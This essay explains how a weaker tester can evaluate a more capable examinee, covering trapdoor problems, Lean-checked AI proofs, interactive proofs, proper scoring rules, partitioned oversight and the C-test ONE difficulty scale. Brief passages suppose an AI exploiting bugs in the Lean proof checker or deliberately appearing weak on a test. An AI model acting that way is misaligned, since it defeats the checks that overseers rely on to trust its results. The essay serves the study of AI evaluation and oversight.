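In *The good judge of intelligence*, Christoph Heine and colleagues studied what people can learn about a stranger's intelligence from a brief look. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* that 198 raters watched 50 one-minute videos of people whose intelligence the researchers had already measured. The people in the videos read out a weather report, described something they had enjoyed, explained the word "symmetry" or acted in a short role-play. The raters judged each person's intelligence on a five-point scale and took the same intelligence tests themselves.

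Raters were more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at perceiving emotions, or more satisfied with their lives. Empathy and gender made no difference. Accurate raters relied on how clearly people spoke and on the content and vocabulary of what they said.

The effect was small. A discussion of the study on the forum of the testing company RiotIQ, *The good judge of intelligence*, gives a correlation of about 0.21 between a rater's intelligence and accuracy. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen raters would be the better judge about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if intelligence made no difference. One minute of video is very little evidence, and longer meetings might produce a larger gap. An examinee can also fake clear speech, so an actor reciting a physicist's script would probably seem very intelligent.

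The study does not show that people are bad at judging those more intelligent than themselves, because it reports each rater's accuracy across all the videos without separating people above the rater's level from people below it. Less intelligent raters see more people above their own level, so they would be less accurate overall if raters were bad only at judging such people. But they would also be less accurate if they were worse at judging everybody.

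### How to test the rule directly

A direct test of Yudkowsky's rule would measure observers and targets on the same intelligence tests, then show each observer pairs of targets and ask which one is more intelligent. With a rating scale, an observer may give the top rating to everyone above a certain point, and choosing between two people avoids this problem. The gap within each pair should be the same, say 10 IQ points, but the pairs should be at different distances from the observer's own score. An observer with an IQ of 100 might compare people at 80 and 90, at 105 and 115, at 120 and 130, and at 135 and 145.

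If the rule is right and the guess of one standard deviation is roughly correct, the average observer should do fairly well on the lower two pairs and little better than chance on the higher two. An observer with an IQ of 130 should be able to judge all four. If both observers failed on the pair at 135 and 145, the more likely explanation would be that the videos did not show the difference. If the average observer did worse than the other by the same amount on every pair, the rule would be wrong, and less intelligent observers would be worse judges of every pair. Distinguishing 60 percent accuracy from guessing would take about 200 independent judgments for each kind of pair.

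The researchers should also ask observers whether each target is more intelligent than they are. This would show whether observers merely can't tell apart the people above them or mistake those people for equals, as Dunning's participants seem to have done with perfect papers. The targets would need to talk through problems hard enough to reveal differences between them, and observers should not learn who solved the problems, because they could then judge by results. Chess would be easier to study, because players' results already show how strong they are. Researchers could show club players the moves and commentary of two stronger players, without the results of the games, and ask which player was better.

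### Whether the tester must resemble the examinee

Two preprints argue that the difficulty comes from how different the tester and examinee are. *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) defines intelligence by how evenly an agent succeeds across the range of situations it can sense. It calls a test efficient if the tester does not have to sample all those situations and the agent's responses again. The paper concludes that a tester must be cognitively close to agents to rank them both accurately and efficiently. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) develops the argument, requiring that the tester and examinee overlap enough in what they sense and how they interpret it. Both papers predict that AI systems will become harder for people to evaluate as those systems develop more independently.

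People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a pattern called the general factor. A human observer can therefore infer more from one success about another person's other abilities than about an unfamiliar machine's. A tester that judges an examinee's overall abilities from a few observations has to make assumptions about the abilities it hasn't observed, and those assumptions are safer when the tester and examinee are alike.

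But the conclusion doesn't follow if the tester only wants to know how often the examinee succeeds. It can usually estimate the success rate to within 5 percentage points by drawing about 385 situations at random, however many situations there are and however strange the examinee is. The tester has to recognise success but doesn't have to think like the examinee, so an amateur can count Kasparov's wins. Random sampling is less useful for finding out whether the examinee succeeds evenly across situations, as the papers' definition requires. An agent that fails in one situation in a thousand has about a 68 percent chance of passing all 385. The tester also can't sample situations it can't set up or detect, so a person without an ultrasound detector would struggle to test how well a bat navigates.

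The argument also doesn't explain why it should be harder to judge a more intelligent agent than a less intelligent one. If judging required similarity, a person testing an octopus would have as much trouble as an octopus testing a person. A brilliant teacher could also be judged better by a pupil who thinks in a similar way than by an equally brilliant stranger who thinks quite differently.

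## Setting problems the tester can check but not solve

A tester that marks another agent's work against its own answers will underrate an agent that knows more than it does. To avoid this, it needs problems whose answers it can check but could not have found itself. It can build a problem around an answer it already has, run a quick check on an answer that is new to it, question the other agent about the answer, or wait to see who was right.

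### Planting the answer

The tester can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the examinee to find them from the product alone. This is a trapdoor problem, meaning that it is easy to create with a known answer but hard to solve without the setter's secret. About one in 345 odd 300-digit numbers is prime, and a computer can tell in a fraction of a second whether a given one is almost certainly prime, so finding two takes very little time. No published method would let an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product, which has about 600 digits, within a human lifetime. The tester can check the examinee's answer with one multiplication.

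Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*, builds a general intelligence test on this principle. One program produces problems along with data hidden from the examinee, and another uses that data to score the answers. In one example, the tester scrambles a Rubik's cube with $D$ random moves. A solution that restores the cube in $M$ moves earns $12D/(1+M)$ points, rounded up. After a 20-move scramble, a 39-move solution earns 6 points and a 19-move solution earns 12. The tester can restore the cube in 20 moves by reversing the scramble, so the 19-move solution is shorter than the one the tester already knows.

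Smith argues that asking for the next number in a sequence rewards people for thinking like whoever wrote the question, and wants problems whose answers do not depend on the setter's opinion. Factoring the 600-digit product is such a problem, because the number has only one pair of prime factors.

A critic might say that factoring tests knowledge of a secret, or computing power, and has little to do with intelligence. The tester knows the answer only because it chose the primes, and could not factor a similar number made by someone else. Two equally able agents could each set the other such a number and both would fail, so failing does not show that an agent is less intelligent than the setter.

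The critic is right about failures, but a pass would still prove that the examinee has a faster method or a more powerful computer than the tester, provided the tester chose the primes at random and kept them secret. A lucky guess would then be practically impossible. The test can't distinguish a faster method from a more powerful computer. A large quantum computer could factor the number quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994, and it would need no other ability.

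Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People assume so because many have looked for a fast method and failed. AI has made such assumptions less comfortable. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk in November of unpublished discoveries that could threaten encryption. A fast factoring method would break many codes but do less harm to the test. An examinee that found the method by itself would still have done something the tester could not. Once the method was public, a pass might show only that the examinee had read about it.

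### Checking an answer that nobody had before

The tester already knows the answer to a planted problem, but for many other problems it can check an answer that nobody has seen before. Suppose the problem is to colour a map of 100 regions with three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ ways to colour the map, but the tester can check the examinee's colouring by looking at each border once.

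Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, such as the coloured map, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) explains that most researchers believe some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971. If somebody found a fast and practical method for every problem in NP, a tester could use it to solve any problem of this kind that it could check.

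The tester doesn't have to know the best possible answer, or even whether one exists. If it has spent a week finding a 900-kilometre route for a delivery van, it can ask the examinee for a shorter one and add up the distances. If the total is under 900 kilometres, the examinee has done better than the tester, even though the tester can't confirm that the new route is the shortest possible.

Smith argued that a quick tester with one examinee is more or less limited to NP problems, because it has to produce the problems and score the answers quickly. NP problems still cover a great deal, including the search for mathematical proofs of limited length. One of Smith's examples in 2006 was whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, has a proof or disproof of at most 500 pages.

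### Proofs that a computer checks

Ordinary mathematical proofs leave small steps to the reader, so checking one requires some of the skill needed to write it. A formal proof spells out every step in a language with exact rules, so a program such as Lean can check each one. This lets a tester mark proofs it cannot follow.

Scott Aaronson was in this position with a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials, each of which can be pictured as a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most $d$ switches adds or subtracts its own amount when all of them are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the reading has variance $v$ across all the settings, then there is a switch that changes the reading, on average, by at least a fixed power of $v/d$ when flipped, however many switches there are. Aaronson and Ambainis had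 shown that the conjecture, if true, would rule out exponential quantum speedups on yes-or-no questions about random data. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a correct proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of its run, and that Lean accepted it. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he said he believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had read and understood the argument.

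The system had done something that specialists had failed to do for 17 years, although Aaronson thought that people would very likely have done it in a few more years. PSI ran the model inside its own software, and Aaronson did not know how much each had contributed, so it is unclear which agent passed the test.

Mechanical checking also works for proofs that are far too long to read. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At ten minutes a page, reading one would take about 20 years of full-time work. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, on powerful machines, one independent checker accepted the whole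 proof in about 28 minutes and another in under four. Here too the examinee was a partnership, since Alpöge had guided Claude, Anthropic's model, for months.

A proof's length is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. In July an OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 50 years. The mathematician Noga Alon said the proof was surprisingly short (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*).

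### What the tester still has to check

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives four questions to ask before trusting a Lean proof that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof avoid exploiting a bug in Lean?

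The first question is the hardest to automate. Buzzard gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3. Nobody could prove this version, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. A mistake that turned a famous problem into an easy one would be worse for a tester, because the examinee could then solve the easy version.

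Mismatches are common enough to matter. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a tester who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have given credit for the wrong theorem. Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was a much better test in this respect because experts had already vetted a short statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

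Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written one is correct. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This matters less to a tester than to someone who wants to learn from the written argument, because an examinee that has formally proved the right statement has solved the problem even if its explanation is wrong.

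An examinee more able than the tester might find a bug in the checker that the tester doesn't know about. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 equals 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. But he observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

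*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes their precautions against accepting a false proof. They ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Two came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The communities also exported the proof as plain data so that any malicious code in the original files could not run.

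### Questioning the examinee

An examinee can prove that a map has a three-colouring by presenting one, but if it says that the map has none, there may be no short proof for the tester to check. The tester can sometimes settle such claims with an interactive proof, in which it asks questions that only an honest examinee could reliably answer.

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, even though each has six points and six lines and every point has two lines. Anyone can see the difference in this case, but two graphs with thousands of points may be much harder to tell apart. If the examinee claims that they are different, the tester can proceed as follows:

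1. It tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels on that graph's points at random.
3. It shows the examinee the shuffled graph and asks which of the two it came from.

If the graphs really are different, an examinee that can tell them apart will always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so even an infinitely intelligent cheat can only guess. A cheat passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability

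$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

which is below one in a million. A colour-blind person could use the same method to find out whether a friend can see a difference between two balls, by hiding them, sometimes swapping them, and asking each time whether they had changed places. The friend's answers would demonstrate an ability that the tester lacks. Graphs would not be a demanding test for a modern computer, because existing programs tell most of them apart quickly.

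A similar method can catch lies about calculations that are far too long to repeat. Suppose the examinee claims to know the total of a formula over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, but a formula with two variables is enough to show how the method works. The formula $g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy$ totals 11 over its four combinations, and the examinee claims the total is 12.

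- The tester asks for the formula in $x$ that is left after adding up over $y$. The true one is $2 + 7x$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To support its claim, the examinee has to give a false one, such as $2 + 8x$, whose values add up to 12.
- The tester picks a random value for $x$, say 5. The false formula gives 42, and the true one would give 37. The tester now asks for the formula in $y$ when $x$ is 5, and its values at 0 and 1 have to add up to 42. The true formula is $11 + 15y$, which gives only 37, so the examinee has to lie again and offers $11 + 20y$.
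- The tester picks a random value for $y$, say 4. The examinee's formula gives 91, but the tester can work out for itself that $g(5,4)$ is 71.

The lie goes undetected only if the tester happens to pick a value at which a false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the tester picks from a million values, the lie succeeds at most about twice in a million attempts. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations but adds only one round for the tester.

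In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a tester with polynomial time can settle, with a tiny chance of error, by questioning an examinee that it doesn't trust. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include whether the first player can force a win in a game like chess, on a board of any size, if the rules set a reasonable limit on the number of moves. In principle, a poor chess player could therefore question an examinee and become almost certain that White can force a win, without understanding any of the moves. Smith thought that a tester would need at least two examinees, playing each other, to go beyond NP. Shamir's theorem shows that one is enough if the tester can ask follow-up questions.

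In practice, the method is too hard for the examinee. To convince the tester of a claim about chess, the examinee would have to carry out calculations over an astronomical number of positions, which is far harder than playing well. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov but could not have done this. Besides rejecting cheats, the test would reject nearly every honest examinee that was merely much more intelligent than the tester.

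Quantum computing researchers face the same problem in practice, because ordinary computers cannot repeat the largest quantum calculations. They can set a planted factoring problem, but solving it correctly does not show that the machine's other answers are correct. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed how an ordinary computer could check a quantum computer's answers by exchanging messages with it, assuming that quantum computers cannot break a certain kind of code. Another approach is to question several examinees separately and compare their answers. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can work for any yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer quickly, even when the calculation uses a black box.

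### Letting events mark the answer

Some answers can't be proved, but the tester can check them later against what happens. A tester who knows nothing about the weather can ask for the chance of rain tomorrow and then see whether it rains. One forecast shows very little, because when a good forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain, it should still stay dry one time in five. The tester needs many forecasts and a fair way of scoring them.

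The most common method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. Lower scores are better. Here a tester and an examinee each forecast five unrelated events:

| Event | Tester | Examinee | Happened? | Tester's score | Examinee's score |
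|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| B | 50% | 20% | No | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| C | 70% | 40% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| D | 40% | 70% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| E | 30% | 60% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | | 0.27 | 0.132 |

The examinee did better overall despite a poor forecast for event E. The tester would have done slightly better by forecasting 50 percent for every event, which always scores 0.25.

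The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when $p = q$. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 80 percent expects to score 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. Without the squaring, the forecaster would expect to score 0.32 by being honest and 0.20 by claiming to be certain, so the test would reward exaggeration.

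The number of forecasts needed depends on how far apart the two forecasters are. Suppose that every event has either an 80 or a 20 percent chance of happening, and that the examinee always knows which. If the tester always says 50 percent, the examinee's lead should be about twice its standard error after some 30 events. If the tester says 70 percent for the likely events and 30 percent for the unlikely ones, reaching the same degree of confidence takes about 260 events. These figures assume that the events are unrelated, because one surprise may make thirty forecasts about the same election all fail together.

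A good score can also come from inside information or influence over the event rather than intelligence. A company's chief executive, for example, would do well at predicting that company's next announcement. The tester can reduce this problem by giving both sides the same information and choosing events that neither can affect. The wait for results is harder to avoid, since a forecast about the next ten years takes ten years to mark.

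### When experts can only rule out an answer

Sometimes no single person can say which answer is right, but a specialist can say that one option is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how a tester can use such judgments to estimate an examinee's accuracy.

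In this method, each question has several options and a specialist for each option. The tester picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the tester knows the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the tester rules out that option and notes whether the examinee had chosen it.

Suppose there are four options, and consider the questions on which the specialist said no. When the examinee is right, the tester never strikes out its answer. When the examinee is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong options, and the tester strikes out that one a third of the time. The strike-out rate is therefore a third of the error rate, which gives

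$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 3 \times \text{strike-out rate}.$$

If the tester strikes out 10 percent of the examinee's answers, it can estimate that 70 percent are correct, but it doesn't know which of the remaining answers are right.

The estimate needs more questions than an ordinary answer key would. At 70 percent accuracy with four options, about 386 ruled-out options give as precise an estimate as 100 full answers. With 1,000 ruled-out options, the estimate will usually be within 6 percentage points of the truth. The estimate is also reliable only if the options are chosen at random. If specialists could rule out whichever option was most obviously absurd, the examinee would rarely have chosen it. An examinee with 70 percent accuracy might then have only 3 percent of its answers struck out, and the formula would put its accuracy at 91 percent. The formula also triples the effect of specialists'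 mistakes, so if they wrongly strike out 2 percent of a perfect examinee's answers, the estimate falls to 94 percent.

### Failures, and questions with no cheap check

A pass is more impressive when the problem is harder, but difficulty is hard to judge before anyone has solved the problem. A failure shows much less than a pass, because the examinee may be more intelligent in most respects but lack one skill, may not have tried, or may have wanted to appear weak. If the problem is to prove an open conjecture, the examinee may also fail because the conjecture is false. The tester avoids this last uncertainty when it has planted the answer, since it then knows that a solution exists.

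The answers to many important questions can't be checked quickly. Smith's examples include designing flood protection for a city and composing a good tune. A tester could ask several examinees to compete or to judge one another's work, but this raises other problems. Smith also suggests that the plan's author, the tester or a committee state criteria that anyone can check, and that the flood plan include a proof that it meets them. The proof would be easy to mark, but somebody would still have to decide whether the criteria were right. A design might provably hold back the largest flood on record but fail in the next one, and the tester may not know enough about rivers to notice what the criteria left out.

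## Grading how hard a problem is before anyone has solved it

An examinee that factors a 600-digit number has done something the tester could not, but the result doesn't show how far ahead the examinee is. To measure the gap, the tester needs problems ordered by difficulty, from ones the tester can solve to ones far beyond it, and must find where the examinee starts to fail.

Test makers usually measure a problem's difficulty by counting how many people solve it. If 80 people in 100 solve one puzzle and 20 solve another, the second is harder. This method can't rank problems that nobody has solved, because they all get a count of zero. A puzzle that a slightly better examinee would solve looks as hard as one that nobody will solve for a century. The count also depends on who took the test, so a stronger group would make the same puzzle look easier. Item response models, which put people and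 questions on one scale, can't rank unsolved problems either, because they work from records of who solved what. A tester therefore has to estimate the difficulty of unsolved problems from the problems themselves.

### Counting bits and steps

Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity by the length of its shortest program. This measure, known as Kolmogorov complexity, works for any output. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give the example of the string 1010101010101010. A program can produce it by printing "10" eight times, and a million digits with the same pattern need a program hardly any longer. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

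Length alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a short program can take a very long time to run. A program that finds the best opening move in chess by trying every possible game might fit on a page, but no computer could finish running it. Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin and written $Kt$, therefore counts running time as well:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\bigl(\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\bigr)$$

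Here $p$ is any program that outputs $x$, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program that takes 32 steps both have a total of 20.

Universal search, a method Levin published in 1973, explains the logarithm. An agent that can check an answer quickly but doesn't know how to find one can try every program in rounds, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes. In round $k$ it runs each program of length $\ell$, up to $k$ bits, for $2^{k-\ell}$ steps and checks any output. The 10-bit program gets one step in round 10, two in round 11 and 1,024 in round 20. The 15-bit program gets 32 steps in round 20, so both finish in the same round. In general, the search reaches an answer in the round that matches its $Kt$.

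With a standard encoding in which no program is the beginning of another, round $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps in total. Round 20 takes up to about a million steps, and round 40 up to about a trillion. Each extra bit of $Kt$ therefore doubles the maximum length of the search.

In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), Levin states that searching in this order is the fastest way to solve any search problem, within a constant factor. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* gives this factor as $2^{\ell(p)}$, so if the best method for a problem is 100 bits long, universal search could take about $10^{30}$ times as long as running that method. Universal search in this form is therefore too slow to use on hard problems, but the tester can still use $Kt$ to measure how much work a searcher with no relevant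 knowledge would need. An examinee that knows something useful may need far less.

### Sequences with one defensible answer

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this measure in an intelligence test called the C-test. The examinee sees the start of a series of letters and has to continue it. The series a, d, g, j has a $Kt$ of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a $Kt$ of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a, z, y, x, which moves back one letter at a time, and a, c, e, which moves forward two.

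Any continuation of a series fits some rule, so the C-test accepts a series only if no rule of similar complexity to the intended one predicts a different next letter. Hernández-Orallo calls this "unquestionability". The series a, d, g, j qualifies. The intended rule starts at a and keeps moving forward three letters, so it has to specify one letter and one step. A rival rule could repeat a, d, g, j forever and predict a, but it would have to specify four letters. Choosing one letter out of 26 takes about 4.7 bits, so the rival needs about 19 bits and the intended rule about 9. Another rival could follow the intended rule except at the fifth letter, but it would have to specify the exception as well as the rule.

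The series a, b, b, c, c does not qualify, because two about equally simple rules fit it. If the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If a appears once and every later letter appears twice, the next letter is d. A tester that marked either answer wrong would be penalising a reasonable reply. Showing a sixth letter would settle which rule was right.

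People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But the shortest program for each series was found by trying programs one after another, so grading an item one bit harder took roughly twice the work. A tester that has to search this way can grade items only up to about the limit of its own search, which is a serious limitation when the examinee is more able than the tester. The C-test's programs also ran on a very simple imaginary computer with no knowledge of the world, so even listing the months would have taken a long program.

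### Letting a language model set the scale

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces the simple computer with a language model and the programs with English descriptions. The new test, C-test ONE, starts with a rule and then estimates how hard that rule would be to find. The tester therefore knows the answer from the start, as it does when it creates a factoring problem by multiplying two primes.

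A language model gives a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word, based on the text before it. A token with a probability of 1 in 8 costs 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10. Familiar phrases are therefore cheap and strange formulas are expensive. The difficulty of an item is

$$\text{bits in the cheapest description that works} + \log_2(\text{tokens generated}).$$

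A description works if the model can use it to continue the sequence correctly. The model is also given the opening terms, so the description only needs to supply information missing from them. If the model can continue the sequence without help, no description is needed and only the tokens count toward the difficulty.

Hernández-Orallo produced the items in four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, the "composer", received a theme, such as snooker balls, and a target number of facts to recall and operations to perform. It wrote a rule and the sequence that the rule produced.
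2. The same model ran the rule again several times without access to the first result. Of 151 items, 107 gave consistent results.
3. The composer reworded the rule and wrote up to six rivals at each of several lengths, all of which fitted the terms shown but then diverged. The software added three standard rivals, one of which repeated the terms shown forever. A smaller "reference model", Qwen3-14B, supplied the probabilities for calculating what each description cost. If a rival cost no more than the cheapest wording of the true rule plus about 21 bits, the price of stating an exception, the software tried again with more terms. This left 71 items.
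4. The reference model tried to continue each sequence with no help, then with hints or full rules. It succeeded on 51 items, which Hernández-Orallo calls "certified".

Qwen3-14B has about 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is small enough to run on one modest graphics card.

One item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. The rule reverses the name of each month, keeps the first three letters of the result and adds the month's number. The shortest full wording of the rule was 128 bits long, so a rival rule could block the item only if it was no longer than 149 bits. The shortest standard rival was about 160 bits, because strings like "hcr3" are so improbable, and the composer's rivals were longer still, so five terms were enough. Qwen3-14B failed without help. It got only 4 of the next 20 terms right with the 38.4-bit hint "nth month", but all 20 with the 39.5-bit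 hint "Month names reversed". The model generated 1,792 tokens, which added 10.8 bits and brought the difficulty to 50.3. The examinees got the item right in 21 of 36 attempts.

An item based on snooker was far harder. Its terms cycle through the ball colours in order of value, and each colour is paired with a number that takes six steps to work out. The fourth ball, brown, is worth 4. Multiplying by its position gives 16, and squaring that gives 256, whose digits add up to 13. Adding the position gives 17, which becomes 71 when reversed. The last step halves even numbers, so 71 stays as it is and the term is "brown 71". Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence only when given the composer's complete rule, and the difficulty came to 303 bits. None of the examinees solved it, even with 60 terms.

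### How well the grades predicted success

Twelve language models took the test, with three attempts at each item. An attempt earned credit only if it gave the next five terms of the sequence correctly. Across the 51 certified items, difficulty and success rate had a rank correlation of -0.79, where -1 would mean that every harder item had a lower success rate. The six strongest models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

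| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Hernández-Orallo fitted a curve to each examinee's results and defined the examinee's ability as the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time. For the ten models also listed in the Epoch Capabilities Index, an independent ranking based on many benchmarks, these abilities had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the index. The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest examinee, fell below one third at a difficulty of about 190 bits. The hardest item was at 380 bits, so the test seems able to measure examinees much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

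The complicated measure of difficulty predicted success only somewhat better than simple ones. The number of characters in the composer's original rule had a correlation of -0.68 with success. The gap was larger for the six strongest examinees on items above 101 bits, with correlations of -0.48 for the full measure and -0.31 for the rule's length. Running time contributed almost nothing, because even 12,000 tokens add fewer than 14 bits. Without it, the overall correlation was -0.78. In practice, the test graded items mainly by how much information someone would need to continue them.

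### Whether the tester can really be weaker

Hernández-Orallo presents the method as a way for a weaker examiner to test a stronger examinee, but the 14-billion-parameter model did not do this alone. The composer, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the rules and the rivals, checked the sequences and marked the answers, and it was nearly as able as the best examinees. When it took the test itself, its ability was 140 bits, compared with 143 for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. It solved 54 percent of the 71 items that survived the search for rivals, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59 percent.

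Even so, the snooker item supports the main claim. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rule but failed all three attempts to work it out from the sequence. A tester can therefore write an item it can't solve and use a smaller model to help estimate the item's difficulty. Marking its own answers doesn't seem to have given Gemini much of an advantage, since it accepted one of its own wrong answers and between zero and three from each of the other examinees.

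The reference model can't be too weak, because it has to carry out the rule. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, certified only 32 items, the hardest at about 190 bits, and the strongest examinees solved most of its hardest items. Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from a different family, certified 38. Some of the gap between these two models and Qwen3-14B may reflect how long each was allowed to work. On the snooker item, the first two stopped after at most 3,000 tokens, while Qwen3-14B needed about 6,000. A small reference model might do better if allowed more tokens.

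#### The top of the scale

Only ten items were above 190 bits, and Qwen3-14B was the only reference model to certify any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. With so few items, its true success rate could be from 3 to 56 percent, so the results don't establish that it is below one third. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges this and expects that doubling the number of items would narrow the range considerably.

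Two of the ten were probably easier than their grades suggested. Their descriptions had to spell out lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, which raised their grades, but the strongest examinees already knew the lists and solved these items on most attempts. Nobody solved five of the others, which have difficulties of about 192, 213, 255, 303 and 303 bits. Counting successes would score all five at zero, so the new scale should be most useful here, but this is also where it has been tested least. The order looks plausible because success falls steadily as difficulty rises among the easier items, but the results can't confirm that the items at 303 bits are harder than the one at 192. That would take a stronger examinee that solves some of the five and not others.

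#### How a grade can be wrong

The reported difficulty is an upper limit, because the search may have missed a shorter description. For the reversed months, the software never tried "Months reversed", which would have taken 38.0 bits instead of 39.5 and might well have worked. A more capable examinee may notice a much simpler rule that neither the composer nor the reference model could find. The error would then be greatest on the items the tester understands least. Hernández-Orallo replies that a longer search can only lower the grades, and reports that extra searching did lower several that looked too high.

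A grade can also be too low if a rule is short to state but almost impossible to work out from its results. For example, a rule might give the first character of a standard hash of each number. A hash is a scrambling function that is quick to compute but hard to reverse. Hernández-Orallo answers that the reference model can't compute hashes unaided, so it would never certify the item. A tester who used a stronger model to grade harder items could lose this protection. Hernández-Orallo also suggests inspecting any item whose description is simple but gets no simpler when the model is given the opening terms, since those terms must reveal very little about the rule. Four of the 51 items were like this, and the examinees did well on three of them.

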